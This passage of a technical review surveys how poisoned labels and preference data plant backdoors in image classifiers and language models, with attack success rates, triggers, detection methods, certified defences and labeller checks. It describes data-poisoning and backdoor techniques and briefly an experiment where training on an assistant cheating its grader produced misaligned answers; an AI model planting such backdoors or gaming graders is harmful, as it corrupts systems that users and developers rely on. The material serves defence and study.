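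The training loss is a score that takes less computation. It equals −ln(p), where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the item's label. The loss is 0.05 for a label with a probability of 95% and 3 for one with a probability of 5%. A related method, area under the margin, takes the model's score for the given label, subtracts its highest score for any other label, and averages the difference over training. Wrong labels tend to have low or negative averages. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification* (2026) explains that the software sets the cut-off by moving some items into an invented extra class and measuring their averages.

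*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) points out that confident learning and area under the margin both train a model on the corrupted dataset. Scoring only items that the model didn't train on is not a general solution. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) found that most methods other than confident learning work better without this restriction.

Other scores use features, the list of numbers into which a neural network converts an item before choosing an answer. Similar items get similar lists. The neighbour test takes the k items whose features are most similar to those of item i and calculates

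d(i) = (number of those k items with a different label from i) / k.

If k is 20 and a photograph labelled "deer" has 18 neighbours labelled "truck" and two labelled "deer", it scores 0.9.

The class-average score compares the item with whole classes:

p(i) = max over c of (fᵢ · μ_c) − fᵢ · μ_g,

where fᵢ is the item's features, μ_c is the average of the features of all items labelled c, g is the label that item i was given, and the dot product measures similarity. If the photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to the average deer and 0.6 to the average truck, it scores 0.3. An item that best matches its own class scores zero. Wrong labels distort the averages, so a trimmed version drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and calculates the average again.

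Another family of methods searches within each labelled class for a group of items that stands apart, rather than checking whether each label fits its item. The theory is that a model with a backdoor represents the poisoned items in an unusual way. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and flags the items furthest along it. SPECTRE adds estimates of the class's normal average and spread that a minority of odd items can't easily distort. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and looks for a suspicious minority.

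### A backdoor made only of wrong labels

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, tested whether an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels. Their method, FLIP, uses optimisation to choose which labels to change. They changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, or 3%, and trained a model on the result. When they added a faint wave pattern to new photographs of trucks, the model classified 99.8% of them as deer, even though none of the training photographs contained the pattern. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 92.4% to 89.9%.

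The attack success rate depended heavily on the trigger and on the type of network:

| Trigger | Network | 300 labels changed (0.6%) | 500 labels changed (1%) | 1,500 labels changed (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave pattern | ResNet-32 | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| Patches in the corners | ResNet-32 | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Three altered pixels | ResNet-32 | 6.0% | 10.8% | 29.9% |
| Wave pattern | VGG-19 | 9.2% | 21.4% | 69.5% |

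With the corner patches, changing 1% of the labels was enough for the attack to work. In a batch that already has 2% honest errors, that raises the error rate to 3%, and the sampling plan with 306 inspections accepts such a batch about two times in three.

Which labels are changed matters as much as how many. When the researchers picked 1,500 labels at random from one class and changed them to the target class, the wave pattern worked only 23% of the time. They had to change 5,000 random labels to reach 95%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs then dropped to 83%, which a buyer would notice.

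FLIP also needs access to much of the dataset. When the attacker had access to 40% of the training photographs, changing 1,500 labels gave a success rate of 74%, but with 20% the rate fell to 22%. An ordinary labeller on a large project sees a far smaller share, and any vote among labellers could also overturn the changed labels. Limiting how much of the dataset one account can see should therefore help against this kind of attack, although colluders could pool what they see.

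Jha and colleagues tested three defences against their own attack. With 1,500 labels changed, SPECTRE reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 1.7%, while two older defences left it at 79% and 86%. They recommended SPECTRE to anyone who trains on labels from outsiders.

### Features that never saw the labels

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) asked what makes a defence against FLIP succeed. They planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 for four pairs of classes, changing 1,500 labels each time. They then applied the same tests to features from different networks, without using any trusted labels.

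The tests were compared by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In one attack, the trigger made the model classify dogs as cats. When the neighbour test used features from the model trained on the poisoned labels, its AUROC was 0.546, barely better than guessing. With features from DINOv2, a public image model trained on pictures without labels, it was 0.967. Training had fitted the poisoned model's features to the false labels, so a dog labelled "cat" ended up among the cats. DINOv2's features didn't depend on the labels, so the same dog was still grouped with other dogs.

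Dey and Islam checked whether features from a small network trained on labels are poor for this purpose even when the labels are correct. They trained the same kind of network on the correct labels and repeated the neighbour test with its features. The AUROC was 0.995, so the poisoned labels had caused the earlier poor result. This was only a control, because a buyer who had the correct labels wouldn't need an audit.

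Training loss on the poisoned model had an AUROC of 0.757, better than the neighbour test on the same model. But using it to catch 90% of the poisoned labels would mean deleting 29,393 correctly labelled photographs, about 60% of all the correct ones. Catching the same share with the trimmed class-average score on DINOv2 features would mean deleting 2,082.

However, better features don't improve every test. In the attack on dogs, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 within the cat class on the poisoned model's features, but 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method relies on traces of a learned backdoor, which DINOv2 doesn't have. A buyer should use independent features for tests that compare an item with its label, and the suspect model's own features for tests that detect an unusual group.

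### What the deletions cost

A search is useful only if it leads to a safer model, so Dey and Islam deleted the suspects and trained a new model on what remained. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Attack | Check | Photographs deleted | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks become deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks become deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 0.97% |
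| Trucks become deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.20% |
| Dogs become cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs become cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs become cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Both checks stopped the attack on trucks, but SPECTRE deleted more than three times as many photographs. Its scores are comparable only within a class, and it doesn't identify which class contains the poison, so it removed 20% of every class. If it were applied only to the right class in the attack on dogs, it would catch 83% of the poisoned labels and remove 1,739 correct ones, which is close to what the class-average check achieves.

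The class-average check can be run without knowing how many labels are poisoned. The neighbour test counts the photographs whose labels disagree with those of more than half their neighbours, and the class-average check deletes that many. It is also fairly quick to run. Calculating the DINOv2 features took about 8% as long as training the model once, while SPECTRE needs an extra full training run to produce the poisoned model whose features it examines.

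In the attack on dogs, the 24.3% rate slightly overstates the remaining damage, because a model trained on correct labels already mistakes 6.1% of dogs with the trigger for cats. The backdoor still works on a substantial share of the other dogs. After the check, the rate was also about 24% in two other attacks, which mislabelled cars as trucks and cats as dogs.

A likely reason is that some photographs look plausible under either label. Dey and Islam counted how many photographs in each class could carry the attacker's label and still agree with at least half of their neighbours. By this test, no trucks could pass as deer, but 265 dogs could pass as cats. The counts for the other two pairs were 72 and 82. About the same share of the attack survived in all three pairs with counts above zero, so the count doesn't predict how much will survive. Dey and Islam trained models for only one pair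 with a count of zero, so that result is weak evidence that such pairs are safe.

The search for bad labels is weakest where categories resemble each other. Honest labellers also make most of their mistakes there, so expert inspection is most useful for those categories.

### Why a better ranking can leave a worse model

Researchers usually compare label-checking methods by AUROC, and it can be badly misleading. Dey and Islam had several methods delete the same number of photographs, 2,728, in the attack on dogs. All of them used DINOv2 features:

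| Check | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The class-average check had the lowest AUROC of the three but left by far the safest model. The table's second measure, AUPRC, explains this result better. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged labels that are really poisoned and recall is the share of poisoned labels that have been flagged. AUPRC averages precision over every level of recall. With 3% of labels poisoned, a random ranking scores about 0.03.

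An invented example shows why the two measures disagree. Take 50,000 labels, of which 1,500 are poisoned. Ranking A puts 1,350 of the poisoned labels at the very top and scatters the other 150 at random through the rest of the list. Ranking B mixes all 1,500 with 4,850 correct labels at the top, in random order, and puts every other correct label below them. Both have an AUROC of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

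But if the buyer deletes the top 2,728 labels, ranking A removes about 1,354 poisoned labels and ranking B about 644. The rankings have AUPRCs of roughly 0.91 and 0.24, respectively. AUROC gives equal weight to every correct label that ranks below a poisoned one, including tens of thousands that no buyer would consider deleting, even though only the top of the list affects the new model.

AUPRC isn't a perfect guide either. The neighbour test and confident learning score almost the same on it, but their models differ by nearly 14 percentage points. Small differences between models mean little, because the class-average result varied by about 2.5 points between training runs. The gap between confident learning and class averages is much too large for that variation to explain. A buyer choosing an audit tool should therefore plant some poisoned labels, run the tool, retrain the model and measure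 the attack success rate.

The class-average check was also the first to fail against an attacker who knew about it. It caught only 1.4% of that attacker's poisoned labels, while the neighbour test caught 58.5% of them.

The study covers one dataset, one type of network, one number of poisoned labels and one trigger that worked. The photographs were unusually easy for DINOv2, which can classify CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy by comparing neighbours, without being trained on them. Medical scans or satellite pictures might not form such clear groups, and Dey and Islam didn't test any.

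A buyer would also have to deal with honest errors, which the experiment left out by treating every label the attacker hadn't changed as correct. A crowdsourced dataset of the same size with 6% honest errors would contain 3,000 more wrong labels. Many of those would rank near the top and could use up most of a budget of 2,728 deletions. Deleting them does no harm in itself, but it would leave more of the poisoned labels in place.

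### When no search can succeed

A more general objection is that a backdoor may look exactly like an ordinary pattern in the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered dataset tended to classify other animals and objects in hats as cats. Nothing in such a dataset is obviously false, since cats in hats exist and the labels are right. Some backdoors even occur naturally. A model trained on unaltered ImageNet can classify a whole scene as a tennis ball if one is added to the photograph.

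Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every search for backdoors has to assume something about the data or the attack. SPECTRE and similar methods assume that poisoned items stand apart in a model's features. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that the poisoned items make the model less accurate on clean items. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues support their conclusion with examples like the hats rather than a formal proof, but the examples are convincing.

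Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the dataset, so that adding one training item with the trigger changes the model's answers more than adding one with any other equally common pattern. They prove that an ideal version of the search finds exactly the poisoned items if this assumption holds and a simple formula predicts the effect of removing training items accurately enough. In tests on CIFAR-10, a practical version worked well against eight attacks, but it needed 100,000 models trained on random parts of the data for each attack. The guarantee doesn't cover FLIP, because it applies to training items that contain the trigger, and no training items in FLIP do.

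The same tests suggest that SPECTRE's success against FLIP doesn't carry over to other attacks. Under one attack that altered both images and labels, models without any defence correctly classified 19.9% of images with the trigger. After SPECTRE removed the examples it flagged, the figure was 20.2%.

A labeller who can change only labels has fewer ways to hide the poisoning than these attackers do. An expert who looks at a clear photograph of a dog labelled "cat" can see that the label is wrong, whatever the labeller's motive. The objection is stronger where a label is a matter of opinion, or where labellers write part of the training example themselves.

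*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) formally proves that some backdoors are undetectable, but its attacker trains the model rather than labelling its data. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that decides on loans. The company can add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature, the technique that proves who sent a message. Without the secret key, someone who can only submit applications to the model cannot feasibly find even one on which it behaves differently from the original.

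For some simple types of model, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank can read the model's internal numbers and all of its training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Detecting the tampering would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

These proofs apply only to an attacker who trains the model or controls its randomness, and a labeller does neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, and cite spectral signatures as a reason. But their result does mean that if a buyer sends its data to an untrusted company for training, even perfect labels don't guarantee a clean model.

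### Predictions that a few labels cannot change

A buyer can also make the model less sensitive to poisoned labels without finding them. A certified defence attaches a number r to each of the model's predictions, with a proof that no change to r or fewer training labels would have altered that prediction.

Such guarantees are useful because ordinary models can be fragile. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, trained a model on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of the test photographs, changing 23 or fewer training labels was enough to reverse the model's answer.

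Their defence considers what would happen if chance reversed each training label with probability q before training. If one answer would win in a share p of all such cases, then on a yes-or-no task the prediction is safe against at least

r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

changed labels, rounded down. With q at 12%, even a share of 99% certifies only one label, so large certificates need an almost unanimous result. Nobody could measure that by training a few thousand models. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead used a simple type of model for which they could calculate a bound on the share directly. With this defence, 81.3% of the dog and fish photographs had correct answers that were safe against 23 changes.

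Partition voting is easier to understand. The software divides the training items into separate groups without looking at their labels, trains one model on each group and takes a majority vote. One changed label can affect only one model. If n₁ models vote for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, and ties go to the winner, the prediction is safe against

r = (n₁ − n₂) / 2

changes, rounded down. With 700 votes against 200, that is 250 labels.

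This formula assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many are needed. Suppose ten models vote eight to two, and changing any one model's vote takes at least 60 wrong labels. An attacker has to change four votes to win outright, which takes 240 wrong labels, so the certificate rises from 3 wrong labels to 239.

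In the simplest yes-or-no version of their calculation, each training label adds to or subtracts from a total, by an amount that depends on how similar its item is to the one being classified. The sign of the total decides the answer. Suppose five labels contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2, for a total of 10. Changing a label reverses its contribution, so changing the first lowers the total to 2, and changing the second as well lowers it to −4. The prediction is therefore safe against one changed label but not two. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) had already described an exact method, but it was practical for only a few hundred training items.

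The certificates for CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training labels, are still small:

| Method | Labels changed | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversal of labels (2020) | 175 (0.35%) | Half of all test photographs |
| Partition voting (2020) | Over 300 (0.6%) | At least half of all test photographs |
| Exact calculation with 10 groups (2026) | 219 (0.44%) | Half of the photographs the model classifies correctly |
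| Exact calculation with one model (2026) | Up to 1,000 (2%) | A small share of test photographs |

The second row comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). The rows aren't directly comparable, because they are based on different models and count different photographs. The 2026 results are also exact only for networks with infinitely wide layers, an idealisation that real networks approach as they get wider. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that dividing the data into 1,000 groups instead of ten lowered their method's median certificate from 219 labels to 173, so heavy division isn't always worthwhile.

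Certificates also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool the model without poisoned training data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). But FLIP's attacks on an undefended network changed between 300 and 1,500 labels, more than most of these certificates allow. An attack that exceeds a certificate's limit may still fail, but there is no proof that it will.

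A buyer could make small certificates more useful by limiting how much each person labels. If no account may supply more than 300 of the 50,000 labels, and each photograph has one label, then no single account can have changed a prediction with a certificate of 300, whichever labels it falsified. The job would need at least 167 accounts. Two accounts working together could exceed the limit, so the buyer would still need identity checks.

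The protection is weakest for rare subjects. Khaddaj and colleagues object that models often depend on patterns that appear in only a few training items, and that partition voting loses accuracy when it separates those items. If the software divides a dataset with 200 comments about one politician into 1,000 groups, at least 800 of the models train on none of those comments.

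## Preference ratings and written answers

A preference label records which of two or more model answers a labeller judged better. These labels are seldom plainly wrong in the way that labelling a dog "cat" is, so a labeller who reverses a few of them can claim that the choices were a matter of taste.

### How comparisons train a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r for how much people would like it. The scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

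Pr(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training sets the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer answer A, the best-fitting lead is about 1. If five of them switch to B, it falls to 0.75. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

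Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −ln σ(β [ln(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]),

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before training, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant that the developer sets. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β ln(p/p₀) as the score. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The model then gives the labeller's choice a probability of 80%, and the loss is 0.22. If a saboteur had reversed the label, the loss would be 1.61, and training would push the model the other way.

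*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that each reversed label has a limited effect in a simple type of model. To make DPO settle on a particular behaviour, an attacker must reverse at least ‖g‖/(2β) labels, where ‖g‖ measures how strongly the original labels pull the model away from that behaviour. A large change therefore takes many reversals, although changing the model's behaviour on a rare subject may take few, because there are few honest comparisons to pull it back.

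### How often honest people disagree

For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations. They spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had all passed two attention checks judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, yet they agreed only 56% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

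The preferred answer also depends on whom the buyer hires. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied a public collection of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, with ties allowed. Even when the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

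People sometimes change their preference when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). They were more consistent when their first preference was strong (74%) than when it was slight (59%).

All this disagreement gives a saboteur cover. Suppose two labellers normally agree on 73% of comparisons, and one of them starts reversing 5% of their answers. Each reversal turns an agreement into a disagreement or the other way round, so

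expected agreement = 0.95 × 73% + 0.05 × 27% ≈ 70.7%.

Over 300 shared comparisons, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a fall of 2.3 points is lost in ordinary variation. In general, reversing a share x of answers lowers an agreement rate of a by x(2a − 1):

| Normal agreement | Fall when one labeller reverses 5% | Shared comparisons needed for the fall to be twice the standard error |
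|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 points | 225 |
| 73% | 2.3 points | 1,500 |
| 71% | 2.1 points | 1,900 |
| 56% | 0.6 points | 27,000 |

In the earlier example of a crowd split into teams of 50, two labellers in the same team shared only 122 items.

Measuring agreement by subject works better here too, but it has limits. If all the reversed answers concern one subject that makes up 5% of the work, the saboteur and an honest labeller share about 15 comparisons on it, and their expected agreement on those falls from 73% to 27%. An honest pair would agree on seven or fewer of the 15 only about 3% of the time, compared with about 97% for a pair that includes the saboteur. But if the buyer checks 20 subjects of that size, about 43% of honest pairs will set off at least one false alarm. It is harder to deal with an honest labeller who has an unusual opinion on the subject, because that labeller can produce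 exactly the same figures as the saboteur.

### What poisoned preferences did to models

Early experiments gave different estimates of how much data an attacker must poison. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a trigger that would unlock harmful answers of every kind. According to Clarke and colleagues, the attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) reported that 0.5% could be enough with DPO.

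Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 models with DPO. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of a dataset so that a trigger would make the model mention a company or political topic. In the other, they poisoned 5% of a different dataset so that the trigger would make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness. A separate scoring model, which normally gave Llama-3-8B about 63 points for helpfulness, measured the damage:

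| Model | Rise in mentions with the trigger | Fall in helpfulness score with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.7 points | 49 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 points | 58 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 43 points | 48 points |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 54 points | 56 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 82 points | 50 points |

Without the trigger, the models' scores usually changed by less than two points. Larger models weren't reliably safer, and a model that resisted one attack could be highly vulnerable to the other. Honesty was harder to damage than helpfulness, and its score never fell by more than 12 points.

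Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but their fitted curve for one attack on Llama-3-8B rises slowly at first. Mentions of the chosen company go from about 0.3% of answers with 1% poison to 4% with 3% poison, then to 79% with 5%. When they changed only the trigger, 3% poison was enough to raise mentions by 94 percentage points. A buyer therefore shouldn't treat an amount of poison that failed in one test as a safe limit.

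Both attacks also added the trigger to the prompts, and the first edited the preferred answers. A labeller who only votes on fixed pairs can do neither, so these results overstate what that labeller could achieve. They are more accurate for a labeller who writes the prompt before judging the answers.

More recently, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make two models express a negative view of AI when a trigger appeared. The attack success rate rose in both models, while their scores on an ordinary benchmark still improved. The models learned to rank the poisoned answers higher, but this preference carried over only partly to their written answers. An auditor may therefore find the poison sooner by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two answers than by reading its output.

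Training methods designed for random labelling mistakes don't necessarily help against deliberate poisoning. Fu and colleagues tried a version of DPO built for noisy labels, and the average damage to helpfulness and harmlessness fell only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. IPO, another variant of DPO, reduced it to 22.7.

### When the labeller writes the answer

Some projects pay people to write model answers, and a saboteur on such a project controls the text as well as the judgement. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 honest ones. Each poisoned example was a piece of creative writing that included a chosen name, place, animal or year. After training, 11 of 12 models mentioned the chosen content in more than 70% of their answers to the same kind of task, under the version of the attack that worked best on each model. The average over all versions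 was 39%.

The task itself set off the behaviour, so no separate trigger was necessary. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared in about 0.5% of answers. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, so a company that ran only those benchmarks would not have noticed the behaviour.

The poison was 1% of the dataset, but that figure makes the attack look more powerful than it was, because the saboteur had supplied every example of the targeted task. On a real project, other people would probably be writing examples for the same task, but an auditor should check that they are.

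In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether one contributor could make a model leak other contributors' questions. With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000 honest ones, they could recover 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.4%, and 5.9% from another, up from 1.9%. The poisoned answers didn't have to be wrong, so an expert checking them for mistakes could have approved every one.

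Filters also did poorly. The best one had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.378. A filter would score about the same if it caught 38% of the poisoned examples and 38% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

Furukawa and Oprea distinguish contributors who submit both the question and the answer from those who only chat with a hosted model, which writes the answers. An attacker has less control when the model writes the answers, but can still choose questions that lead it to write what they want. A buyer should record who wrote each part of an example, because the labeller may have written all of it or only the question.

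Sun and colleagues found that an easy change, training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, substantially reduced the attack's success. But this also teaches the model the questions, which are what leaked in Furukawa and Oprea's main experiments, where training covered both questions and answers.

### Why more clean data can backfire

A company that suspects a few examples are poisoned can strengthen a backdoor if it orders more honest work to dilute them. The experiment with handwritten digits described earlier showed this effect, and Clarke and colleagues also found it in language models.

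Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. The lists contained no German words, so reading them would not have revealed the poison.

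The effect doesn't depend on such hidden signals. In another test, each of the 600 poisoned examples was a request from Michael for the name of a bird, answered with an old-fashioned name. Training on these alone made 8% of a model's general answers to Michael sound as if they came from the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names for other users raised the figure to 72%.

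Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model, and the reasoning is the same as for the digits. Training on the poisoned examples alone tends to credit the strange behaviour to the task, and clean examples of the same task shift the credit to the trigger. The share of the behaviour that the trained model picks up is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for clean data on the same task. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% with no clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples of the same task and 76% with 100,000. Unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%.

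So more honest work on the same task, the clean data a buyer would most naturally order, is the riskiest kind. Unrelated data isn't reliably safe either. One experiment trained a model on examples of an assistant cheating its grader, with an instruction to cheat. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. Mixing in honest answers to similar tasks raised the figure to 15.7%, and general instruction data raised it to 9.7%. With mathematics problems, it was 6.0%.

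In other studies that Clarke and colleagues cite, clean data weakened the poison or made no difference, so a buyer can't know in advance what effect it will have. Their own language-model experiments used two small models and poison they made themselves. Removing whatever sets the poisoned examples apart may work better than diluting them with clean data. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the users' names, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment that they tried. They suggest standardising templates and tags before mixing data from different sources, but haven't tested this as a defence. Standardising would also miss a trigger that is part of the text's meaning.

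In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so reading the examples for harmful content isn't enough.

### Which checks still help

Some buyers show labellers the same comparison twice to see whether they choose the same answer. This exposes people who click at random, but it can make a saboteur look more reliable than an honest labeller. Honest people chose the same answer only 68% of the time after three days, while somebody who always prefers the answer that flatters one company can be perfectly consistent. Very high consistency on one subject is a reason to check a labeller's work, although a strong honest opinion would produce it too.

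Written reasons give the auditor something to check. If a labeller writes that an answer has the wrong date, an expert can look up the date. Having to give reasons would also probably have made sabotage harder for the contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst answers. The experts for *GDPval* justified their choices in detail, but each comparison took more than an hour, and few buyers could afford that for a whole dataset. Buyers could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of comparisons and on every comparison about a sensitive subject. None of the experiments described here tested whether reasons expose a saboteur, and a reason such as "the tone is warmer" is hard to refute.

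A statistical model can also account for each labeller's tastes by estimating a shared score for each answer plus a personal adjustment, for example for a labeller who likes short answers. This stops the model from treating honest differences as errors. But a saboteur's steady preference for one company would also show up as a taste, indistinguishable from a sincere one. The buyer can still see the preference and decide whether a chatbot should learn it.

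Such models need records that many datasets lack. Jha wanted to compare groups of labellers in four public datasets but could use only two. Of the other two, one had only one labeller per conversation, and the other published only combined scores, without labellers' identities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps a measure of how much people disagreed about each item, which preserves some honest disagreement but doesn't let an auditor identify individual labellers.

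Limiting each labeller's influence works without having to judge their motives. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that under an existing training method, one labeller who misreports their preferences can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. They propose training a separate reward model for each labeller and taking the median of each weight. If five labellers' models give weights of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 50 to praising a certain company, the average is about 10, but the median is 0.1.

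They also proved that if a method never gives any labeller a reason to lie, the model it produces can, in the worst case, satisfy k labellers only 1/k as well as the best possible model. The median method gives only approximate protection against lying, and it needs enough comparisons from every labeller to estimate a separate reward model for each. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary training leaves little room for manipulation when labellers have clear preferences on every question. Both results are about people who misreport what they want, but a saboteur who sincerely wants the model to favour one company can partly succeed by voting honestly.

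Another approach limits the influence of each comparison. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate before training how much each comparison could move the model if somebody had reversed it, then remove those that could move it most. They reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured the distance between the trained model and one trained on the original labels. When the attack reversed exactly the most influential comparisons, removing them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular behaviour, with another safeguard already in place, the removal cut it only from 0.130 to 0.118.

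With fewer reversed labels, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack, because it also discards honest comparisons. The buyer also has to guess the maximum number of reversed labels. The limit applies to comparisons rather than labellers, so a labeller with 10,000 unremarkable comparisons can still have a lot of influence. The defence therefore doesn't replace a cap on how much work one account may do.

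Finally, the buyer can test the trained model. Because of the dilution effect, it is best to compare a model trained on the full dataset with one trained on the same data minus a suspect's work. The test questions should cover the sensitive subjects and tasks, since ordinary benchmarks missed the attacks by Sun and colleagues. An auditor may not need the exact trigger, but would miss one unlike anything they try. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to be unhelpful if the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025, it was also unhelpful for 2026 and 2027. In the experiment on cheating, an instruction that only resembled the original also produced some of the bad behaviour.

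### Minority views

Any check that penalises disagreement can suppress honest minority views. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups and passed that bias on to the trained model. If most labellers find a joke harmless but the few who belong to the group it mocks don't, a filter based on agreement would remove the people best placed to judge it.

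Auditors can check whether each labeller's ratings are consistent with each other instead of with the majority's, which would keep labellers who consistently hold minority views. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found some labellers who were clearly inconsistent. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency in the study's data, so removing inconsistent labellers shouldn't target any particular group.

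That reply is only partly convincing. Dropping the inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, so the filter would make the data stricter as well as cleaner. It would also miss a saboteur who labels consistently, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it produces a better reward model.

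It is fairer to use disagreement to decide which labels an expert reads, and to remove people only when their reasons turn out to be false. Caps on influence are fair in that they apply to everyone, but the way the buyer combines the capped votes still matters. If 30% of labellers want the model to do something and the rest don't care, an average gives their wish some weight and a median gives it none, whether the 30% are sincere or colluding. On questions of fact, a buyer can reasonably choose the median and accept that it may ignore an honest minority. On questions of value, no rule based only on the votes can both protect an honest minority and shut out a hostile one of the same size, so somebody has to judge what the minority is asking for.
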